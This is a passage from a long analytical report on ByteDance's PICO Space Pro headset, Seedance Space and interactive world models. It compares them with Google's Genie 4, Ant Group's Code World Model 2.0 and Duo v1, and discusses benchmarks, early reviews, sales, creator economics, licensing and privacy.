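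Objects and visual details can still drift within that minute. Google DeepMind says this becomes more noticeable as the session goes on, after several complicated text changes, or when the user moves around the scene. People normally do these things in an interactive world, and Tim did much the same on stage when he flew through the room, added a spoon and drew a door. Google's newest model can lose details this way, so ByteDance's probably can too.

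The other limits on Google's list would also affect ByteDance's planned uses. Text is often legible only if it was in the opening description, so a shop sign that appears halfway through may be gibberish. Google's model does not depict real places with full accuracy. Interactions among several users or independent characters remain difficult to simulate, which would be a serious handicap for a multiplayer game.

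Genie 3 now offers longer sessions than its successor. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that Google extended them to three minutes in November and added "world chaining". Chaining presumably lets users pass from one generated world into another, as Tim did through his door. The newer model, with better pictures, sound and a planner, probably costs more to run, which could explain its shorter limit, but Google hasn't given a reason.

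Google widened access to Genie 4 quickly, starting with trusted testers. On 18 November it opened the model to eligible subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, in the web app Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Members of the cheaper Pro plan could join a waiting list (らぼまる, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*, 2026). A day later, 23 days after the announcement of Genie 4, developers could use it in their own software through the Gemini API. By contrast, the model ByteDance demonstrated had no known public release eight weeks after Tim's talk.

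Genie 4, Runway's GWM-1 (announced in December 2025) and Alibaba's HappyOyster all generate video live while the user steers it.

### Keeping the world in code

In November 2026 Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, released Code World Model 2.0 with Westlake University and Zhejiang University. It splits up the work that Genie 4 does in one network. A conventional program tracks the objects, the rules of movement and the camera, and an AI model called Invoker-Render generates the images.

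The two communicate through what the team calls a proxy, a crude moving sketch of the scene. 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026) describes a car race in which the program draws each car as a simple 3D shape. When the player moves the gamepad stick, the program turns the shape, and Invoker-Render renders a realistic white car turning the same way. The sketch is like Seedance's clay render, except that it changes while the user plays.

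Invoker-Render accepts five kinds of proxy: a map that labels each region, sparse 3D boxes, an outline of the main subject, shaded solid shapes, and boxes combined with skeletons. Boxes are enough for cars on a road, but the model needs skeletons for two people fighting, because a box doesn't show the position of a fighter's limbs. If the program sends only a rough figure, the model generates the steps and arm swings itself. The team trained it on about 200 hours of footage paired with proxies, and collected about 150 of those hours itself.

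The most striking result is a race that ran for 30 minutes without a cut or a restart. The team also published two shorter comparisons of almost five minutes each. The race is about 30 times as long as a Genie 4 session, but the two figures measure different abilities. The program sends Invoker-Render each bend, so the model doesn't have to store the track's layout. It does have to keep the appearance of things steady, such as the car's colour and the texture of the road. A race also passes the same places on every lap. The team chose this example, and a walk through a crowded market might well go wrong sooner.

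Keeping the appearance steady for so long is still an achievement, because errors in colour and texture build up even when the layout is right. The team trained the model in three stages to prevent this. They first taught it to continue real footage, then footage with deliberate flaws. Next, they distilled it to remove noise in four steps per block, using adversarial training to keep the detail sharp. Finally, they trained it on long runs of its own output, a remedy Lin and colleagues at ByteDance had used in 2025.

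The software also saves time between blocks. Each block would normally need six passes through the network: one to store the previous block, one to read the new proxy and four to remove noise. The team combined the first two with the first round of noise removal, which left four passes. While the model generates one block, the software prepares the next proxy and decodes the previous block. The system runs on a server with eight graphics cards. The team released the model's weights and the streaming software, including a browser page that works with a gamepad, so anyone with such a server can try it.

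To get this stability, somebody has to write the program, as with Pico's apps. The first version of Code World Model proposed having an AI coding agent write it. If a player asked for a giant spoon, the agent might add it in seconds or minutes, while Genie 4 can start drawing one in the next frames. ByteDance has most of the parts for a similar system, since Pico's new tools already let an agent write 3D apps and Seedance can already paint over a clay render. To combine them, ByteDance would need a version of Seedance that runs in real time.

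Some companies generate lasting 3D geometry instead of video. In November 2025, World Labs, the start-up led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into a 3D scene that the user can edit and download. Tencent's HY-World 2.0 also produces 3D scenes for use in game engines.

Scenes built from lasting geometry avoid much of the delay found in generated video, but little happens in them unless a developer adds it. A world model in the sense used here must generate events itself, such as a river flowing or a dog barking at someone. HY-World 2.0 and Marble are therefore closer rivals to Pico's app-building tools than to the model in Bloomberg's report.

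### A world that answers back

Ant Group also worked on a quite different system, Duo v1, with the company 西湖心辰. The user talks while a camera films her, and she needs no keyboard or mouse. In an example from 机器之心's *两个世界彻底「连上了」！全新世界模型Duo v1开启实时交互* (2026), she holds a bottle of water out to the screen, and the on-screen character reaches out and takes it. When they talk about Hangzhou's West Lake, the scene behind the character changes from daylight to the lake at night.

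The system has two modules. The first follows the conversation and decides in each short period whether to say something new or wait. Most periods in the training data contained no new speech, so the team gave more weight to the periods with speech to keep the module from staying silent too often. The second module generates the character's voice, face and movements together with the background, in four rounds of noise removal.

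The published timings break the delay into parts, which Google's and ByteDance's accounts don't. Duo v1 produces 720p video at 24 frames per second in 17-frame blocks, each lasting about 708 milliseconds.

| Stage | Time per block |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | 90–160 ms |
| Generating picture and sound | 200–450 ms |
| Transfer, display and the rest | about 40 ms |
| Total | about 330–650 ms |

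The total is always shorter than the block, so the system can keep up. But the model uses only what the user did before a block began. If she holds out the bottle just after a block begins, the gesture has to wait up to 708 milliseconds for the next block and then another 330 to 650 for the result, or about 1.0 to 1.4 seconds in all. That delay is tolerable in conversation, where people often take a moment to answer, but far too long for a view that has to follow a turning head.

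Duo v1 is a useful guide to the part of ByteDance's plan that involves spoken commands. A system could respond to movement and speech at different speeds, using fast reprojection for head movement and taking about a second to carry out a command such as "make it night". Ant Group has released Duo v1's code and weights, so ByteDance's engineers could study how it works.

### What the tests measure

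The best score on the Apple-π physics benchmark was 0.473 in July 2026, but the benchmark doesn't measure an interactive model's response time or its memory of a room. A high score for Seedance would apply only to the physics in the clips it generates, and ByteDance would have to change the model considerably to make it respond in real time. Genie 4 came out three months after the test, so 0.473 can't be used to judge the current state of the art either.

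Ant Group's team ran a larger comparison for Code World Model 2.0. It used 140 sequences held out from training to test Invoker-Render and three other recent models that draw video live from a proxy. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the results in pairs, without being told which system made which, on picture quality, structure and movement, faithfulness to a reference image, and overall preference.

The team converted the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. In a common version, a model with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). Invoker-Render came first on all four measures. It scored 1343.2 for overall preference, 97.9 points ahead of its closest rival. By that formula, it should win about 64% of comparisons with that rival, and it won 62.9% (88 of 140). It won 82.9% and 92.9% against the other two models.

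The other models generated worlds that became inconsistent during long sessions. An underwater reef gradually turned into bright sky, a running deer lost its antlers, and a red sports car faded to off-white.

The lead over the closest rival is probably real. With 140 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a result of 62.9% by about 4 percentage points either way. But the team that built the winner also chose the sequences and the opponents, and an AI judge may score some styles higher than people would. 机器之心's account labels the strongest opponent only as "Other Work-3", so its readers can't tell whose model it was. The test also favours systems that take certain inputs, so Genie 4, which takes text, keys and mouse movements, would have been at a disadvantage.

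The model shown in October has no comparable result. The closest published scores for a ByteDance system are from Lin and colleagues' 2025 world-exploration version.

郑佳美 proposes a better test of cause and effect in interactive models, which keeps the starting scene fixed, changes one action and checks whether the outcome changes as it should. For example, the robot arm could release its liquid above the target hole in the plate in one run and clearly off target in another. If the plate fills both times, the model is following the instruction whatever the arm does. Because generation involves chance, a tester would have to repeat each version many times and compare how often the plate fills. A judge that sees only the pictures could share the model's errors, so 郑佳美 recommends independent checks where possible, such as a simple program that tests whether moves in a board game are legal.

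Genie 4 has an API, so outside developers can try such experiments on it and check its response time and its memory of a room. They cannot do this with ByteDance's interactive model, which is not yet available outside the company.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table sets ByteDance's systems beside five others. "Not reported" means that the accounts described above give no figure.

| System | What it generates | What the user controls | Picture, speed and delay | Length | Who can use it |
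|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | Frames | Movement; events by text | 720p, 24 fps; delay not reported | Three minutes | Users of Project Genie |
| Genie 4 | Frames and sound | Movement by keyboard and mouse; events by text | 720p; frame rate and delay not reported | About a minute | AI Ultra subscribers; developers through the Gemini API |
| Code World Model 2.0 | Frames painted over a layout kept in code | Gamepad; anything the code defines | Not reported | 30 minutes in a demonstration | Anyone with suitable hardware |
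| Duo v1 | Frames and sound, centred on a character | Speech; gestures and objects shown to a camera | 720p, 24 fps; 330–650 ms per block | Not reported | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Xie and colleagues' headset system | Frames | Head and hands | 11 fps; 1.4 s | Tasks of 8 seconds | Research prototype |
| The reported model | Frames | Voice or movements | 20 fps; about 0.05 s, both from one unnamed person | Not reported | No known release |
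| The demonstrated model | Frames or geometry, not disclosed | Keyboard, mouse, text, drawing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No known release |
| Seedance Space | Finished 180-degree stereoscopic video | The prompt beforehand; direction of view afterwards | Frame rate and generation time not disclosed | Not disclosed | Owners of a PICO Space Pro, in China |

The demonstrated model is the closest match for Genie 4. Both let a user move with keyboard and mouse and add things by text, and the accounts of Tim's talk describe nothing that clearly goes beyond what Google offers. Google's system has a large practical advantage because subscribers can use it and find its faults. 机器之心 says that people who have used Genie 4 found it somewhat short of expectations, though it says this in an article promoting a rival approach. ByteDance has not yet let users test its model in the same way, so the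 absence of complaints doesn't show that it works better.

The reported 20 frames per second is lower than Genie 3's 24, and 字母榜 describes it as merely free of stutter. The difference is only about 8 milliseconds per frame, which faster chips or a smaller picture could easily eliminate. It would be more useful to know the resolution at which each model reaches its frame rate and how long its world stays consistent. For headset use, the fairest comparisons are with systems that have run in one, such as Xie and colleagues' prototype and Zhang and colleagues' Vidu S2. ByteDance is not known to have shown an interactive world in a headset.

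Seedance Space serves a different purpose from Genie 4. Its videos can fill half a sphere in stereo, which Genie 4 doesn't offer, and an editor can join its clips beforehand into a story much longer than a minute. Genie 4 responds to its user, which Seedance Space is not known to do. A studio choosing between them would be choosing between a film and a game. It would learn more from comparing Seedance Space with stereo cameras, conventional computer graphics, or research systems for immersive video such as *EPIC*. The relevant tests are whether the two eyes' views match, how sharp the picture is away from the centre, and how much each finished minute costs, including failed clips.

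Systems for training machines also need to be considered separately. 字母榜 cites Nvidia's Cosmos, which simulates scenes for robots, self-driving cars and industrial cameras. A developer of delivery robots can wait overnight for footage but needs wet cups to slip at the right moment, while a headset wearer needs the next frame at once and may never notice that a cup fell too slowly.

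## How reviewers, developers and critics received it

As of 6 December, the PICO Space Pro had been on sale for four days, so only first impressions of it were available. Commentary on ByteDance's interactive model had begun in the autumn, but it was based on a stage demonstration and a news report rather than hands-on use.

### October: a welcome, then impatience

Five days after Tim's demonstration, 新眸 welcomed it as a sign that people could now watch and discuss ByteDance's model. The column quotes one person online who called the model the real metaverse and expected it to revive Apple's Vision Pro, and another who thought it was just a video generator under a new name. The published accounts don't establish whether the model responded live, so neither could be sure.

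新眸 thinks ByteDance's main advantage is its audience. ByteDance started with video that people already watch, whereas Meta started with hardware and a 3D world that the columnist compares to an empty city. ByteDance's free short-drama app, 红果 (Hongguo), had 356 million monthly users in May, according to the data firm QuestMobile, and in February users spent an average of 125 minutes a day on it. ByteDance could offer interactive dramas to this existing audience.

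Such a large audience would also be expensive to serve. If 1% of Hongguo's users spent ten minutes a day in a generated world of their own, ByteDance would have to run an average of about 25,000 streams at once, and more in the evening. Its 2025 research model needed one Nvidia H100 chip for each stream, even at low resolution.

The column also cites the reported frame rate and latency as evidence that ByteDance's cloud rendering and streaming are ready for use, but both figures come from one unnamed person and aren't enough to establish that.

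On 29 October, a day after news of Genie 4 reached China, 字母榜 told Zhang Yiming to hurry up and release the world model. The column argues that his talent is turning technology into simple products. ByteDance reduced finding the next video to one swipe, though it didn't invent recommendation algorithms. A world model would need something equally simple, because few people will learn about camera settings and 3D engines before they start.

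The columnist also warns that an endless supply of worlds does not guarantee good experiences, because a generated world without a goal, characters and conflict is just a space. Somebody has to devise the opening situation and the rules, and the columnist expects "world model designer" to become a job. This would favour ByteDance, which already has millions of people making videos with its tools. The drawbacks the columnist lists are a modest frame rate, network problems that can break the illusion, and cloud costs that rise with every user.

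Guo Tao, the investor whom 李 interviewed in September, said ByteDance's strengths included its data and its experience managing large amounts of computing. Besides the shortage of physical data, he saw gaps in staff and simulation tools, and he doubted that ByteDance could simply move its short-video business into three dimensions. He expected world models to take three to five years to become usable on a large scale.

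ByteDance's data advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a swipe shows that a viewer lost interest in a clip but not what she would have seen if she had turned left. Headsets could record that missing information, since they track the wearer's head and hands while filming what is in front of her. Pico already sells to companies that collect first-person data for robots, and says its robotics-related business grew about tenfold in 2026. It has not said whether ByteDance may train its own models on any of that data.

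### Who tried the headset

A reporter from 智东西 tried the PICO Space Pro in the exhibition area after the launch event. The reporter, who had also used a Vision Pro, found Pico's headset lighter and more comfortable, with a wider view and sharper text. They also noticed almost no delay and saw the real room clearly. These impressions concern the headset's screens, cameras and fit, not the video model.

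The Chinese technology outlet 差评 published a longer test, *真正把头戴设备玩明白的，可能是字节旗下的PICO…* (2026), at midnight after the launch. It used sensors to measure the pressure several headsets put on four points of the forehead and cheeks. One point under the Vision Pro reached about 40, while most readings under Pico's headset were in the teens or lower. The tester could also read a verification code on a phone without taking the Pico headset off, which had been difficult with earlier models. 差评 probably had a headset before the public did, since a test rig like this takes time to prepare.

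差评 is also the best source on how the generated video looks. Its writer watched 万妖图录, an AI-made fantasy drama that many people already knew from their phones. The new version extends the picture to both sides, so a viewer can watch the hero or look at his surroundings. The writer felt a little as if he were sitting in the scene, and the characters and special effects felt much more immediate to him than on a phone.

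This is encouraging, but it is a judgement of professionals' finished work. According to 差评, Pico recruited short-drama creators to improve the artwork, camera work and scripts of several existing series for the 180-degree versions. They could presumably discard bad clips and try again. A person who speaks one sentence into PICO Story may get something much worse. 差评 says the app can generate video but doesn't describe making a clip or report a waiting time, clip length or visible fault. Buyers would have learned more about the model from an hour's test of the app with ten ordinary requests than from another comparison of headset weights.

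Outside China, the virtual reality blogger Skarredghost watched the launch on a livestream and praised the headset's specifications. He had not tried it himself but reported that another site, VR AR World, found it comfortable for more than an hour. UploadVR and Road to VR, two of the best-known English-language virtual reality sites, do not appear to have published hands-on tests by 6 December, probably because Pico sells the headset only in China.

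### Comfort for the eyes

Long sessions matter more for Seedance Space than for most headset software because it is meant for watching films. Pico cites an assessment by the testing company SGS in which people wore the headset for 120 minutes. The assessment supports the claim that the headset sits comfortably on the head, but not that two hours of generated video are comfortable for the eyes. 差评 does not mention motion sickness.

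One possible source of discomfort is the conflict between where the eyes point and where they focus. When a generated cup appears close to the viewer, her eyes turn inwards as they would for a real cup. But the screen's optical distance is fixed, so her eyes have to stay focused further away. 爱范儿 describes this as a major reason people get dizzy in headsets and credits Pico's fast-focusing lens with solving it.

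The lens probably doesn't solve this problem, because it appears to sit in the cameras that film the real room. It helps the wearer read her phone, but it can't change how her eyes focus on a generated video. Makers of immersive dramas would therefore have to limit the problem in the usual way, by keeping important objects from coming too close. Errors in the generated depth could add to the strain, and nobody has yet published a test of how common they are.

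### Articles from the same press text

Much of the launch coverage is not independent. 辛's article on the technology site IT168 is labelled "original", but 成妍菁's *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验* (2026), published on 雷峰网 a few hours later, opens with the same words. Part of that opening also appears in DoNews' *PICO 发布全新 MR 旗舰产品 PICO Space Pro，构建全新空间智能体验* and in 财经网's *对话PICO业务负责人李晓凯* (2026), although 财经网 adds its own interview.

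These articles are good evidence of what Pico announced, but their number is not evidence of how well the product works. 爱范儿's long, enthusiastic article is harder to classify because it includes original opinions and calls the price reasonable, but describes no test and often relies on phrases such as "according to Pico".

### Is content the real problem?

Li Xiaokai took over Pico from its founder, Zhou Hongwei, in July 2026, after years in charge of its core products and optics. Content accounts for three of the five problems in his "5C" account of the industry. He told 财经网 and other outlets that AI had made content much cheaper and faster to produce over the previous six to twelve months, which was why his team had worked with Seed on Seedance Space. He believed the new headset had made major progress on all five problems.

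Pico's history gives some reason for doubt. 钛媒体's *PICO赢下苹果，但字节硬件又一次放了空枪*, a critical column published on 7 December, recalls that in 2022 Pico staged virtual concerts by the singers Wang Feng and Zheng Jun and showed the football World Cup in its headsets. Pico also sold the Pico 4 from 2,499 yuan, about 400 yuan below one brokerage's estimate of the cost of its parts. Two Pico models made up about 65% of the Chinese market that year, but the success didn't last after ByteDance turned its attention to AI.

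This doesn't refute Li, because a concert gives people a reason to put on a headset for one evening, and the low price makes it hard to tell how much the content contributed. A steady supply of new video might work better, but the 60 minutes Pico promises each day is less than half of what an average Hongguo user watches, and no viewer will like all of it.

The market for smart glasses provides a stronger objection. According to IDC research figures cited by 钛媒体, companies shipped 548,000 headsets worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 23.3% fewer than a year earlier, and 2.49 million audio and camera glasses, 54% more. These glasses generally have no display, so they can't show immersive films. People evidently buy a light device that is useful during the day even if they can't watch anything on it. This suggests that comfort and cost, the last two of Li's five Cs, may deserve more weight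 than he gives them. Li himself said that people can use glasses in more places and for more of the day, but Pico's are still at an early research stage.

Li also told reporters that one of the headset's main values was letting users walk into a story and interact with it instead of watching from outside, according to 字母榜's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？* (2026). That description fits the interactive model in Bloomberg's report better than it fits Seedance Space.

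字母榜 called the headset solid but thought Pico had tried to make it do everything, including office work, films, games and programming. Li conceded that designing for one purpose would have been much easier. The columnist worried that a buyer who asks why she needs an expensive headset will get a long list of uses but no single convincing one. 差评's writer, who admired it far more, said he might not buy one because of the price.

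钛媒体 offers a different explanation for why ByteDance persists with headsets. The company has tried to have its Doubao assistant control other companies' phone apps, but was refused permission for 155 of them, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. No other company can shut the assistant out of ByteDance's own headset. ByteDance therefore has a good reason to want one, though this doesn't give customers a reason to buy it.

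### Early sales

The only sales report so far covers a small batch of 1,000 headsets, split across Pico's online shops. A 钛媒体 column says that early on 6 December they sold out within ten seconds at Pico's official shops on Douyin, JD.com and Tmall, and within two minutes at its own online shop. The column calls this the official start of sales, but Pico had been selling the headset since 2 December. The batch was probably the stock for the last day of the introductory price.

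The sellout shows that at least 1,000 people wanted the headset at a discount of 2,500 yuan, but some may have hoped to resell it, and it is unclear how many people will pay full price. Li gave no sales target and said he cared just as much about whether people would keep using the headset, which is too early to judge after four days.

### What film-makers and developers stand to gain

字母榜 says that developers who tried the headset at the launch praised it, but doesn't name any of them. 字母榜, 差评 and 财经网 don't quote any film-makers or short-drama producers. Some producers have shown interest by adapting their series, though Pico recruited them and may have paid for the work.

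Their next decision will depend on money. Suppose a 20-minute film made with Seedance Space costs 100,000 yuan. If all 5,000 buyers of the discounted headsets watched it, the film would have to earn 20 yuan per viewer to cover its cost. If only one in ten watched, it would have to earn 200 yuan per viewer. The same producer could put a flat drama on Hongguo and reach hundreds of millions of people. Until Pico has many more users, it will probably have to pay for much of its library itself.

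字母榜 reports that Pico's team did not directly answer when asked how it would share revenue with creators. The columnist notes that earlier spending on rights and subsidies failed to make Pico's catalogue thrive, and thinks it is too early to say whether cheaper production will do better or how many developers will join.

The evidence on Pico's programming tools is a little better because someone outside the company has used them. One of 差评's staff connected PICO CLI to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and described an app in a few sentences. When the wearer looks at a person or an object, the app retrieves stored memories and information about it. The article does not say how long this took or how often the app was wrong.

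### Films, faces and privacy

Lignel reports that Pico has not explained how it licenses the PICO Story option that places users in a scene beside film stars. A film's owner can license its pictures and characters, but actors have separate rights over their own faces. China's Civil Code generally requires a person's consent before others make or use their likeness, so a contract with a studio may not be enough.

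PICO Story also converts classic films into immersive versions. If users choose from a list that Pico has licensed, the feature resembles an ordinary streaming deal, but if they can upload any film, Pico would be helping them make new versions of works it has no rights to. Pico licenses material for its own library, and its partners include BBC Studios and the company behind *Three-Body*, but each contract has limits. For example, permission for an interactive *Black Mirror* experience would not automatically cover the virtual reality version of the series announced in 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，集成于PICO Space Pro头显* (2026).

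Seedance had already brought ByteDance into conflict with Hollywood. In February 2026, soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, users circulated clips that imitated famous actors and studio characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works without permission on a massive scale, and Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. A filter that blocks famous faces would also block PICO Story's film-star scenes, so ByteDance presumably has to make exceptions for particular actors or films. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of those exceptions.

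Privacy may become a problem when Pico starts selling the headset abroad. The device scans rooms, tracks its wearer's eyes and lets Doubao see what is in front of her, and 差评 reports that other companies' apps can use the eye tracking too. With an app like the one 差评's colleague made, a wearer could easily look up information about bystanders without their knowledge. Pico's managers told reporters that they would adapt their approach to each country's laws.
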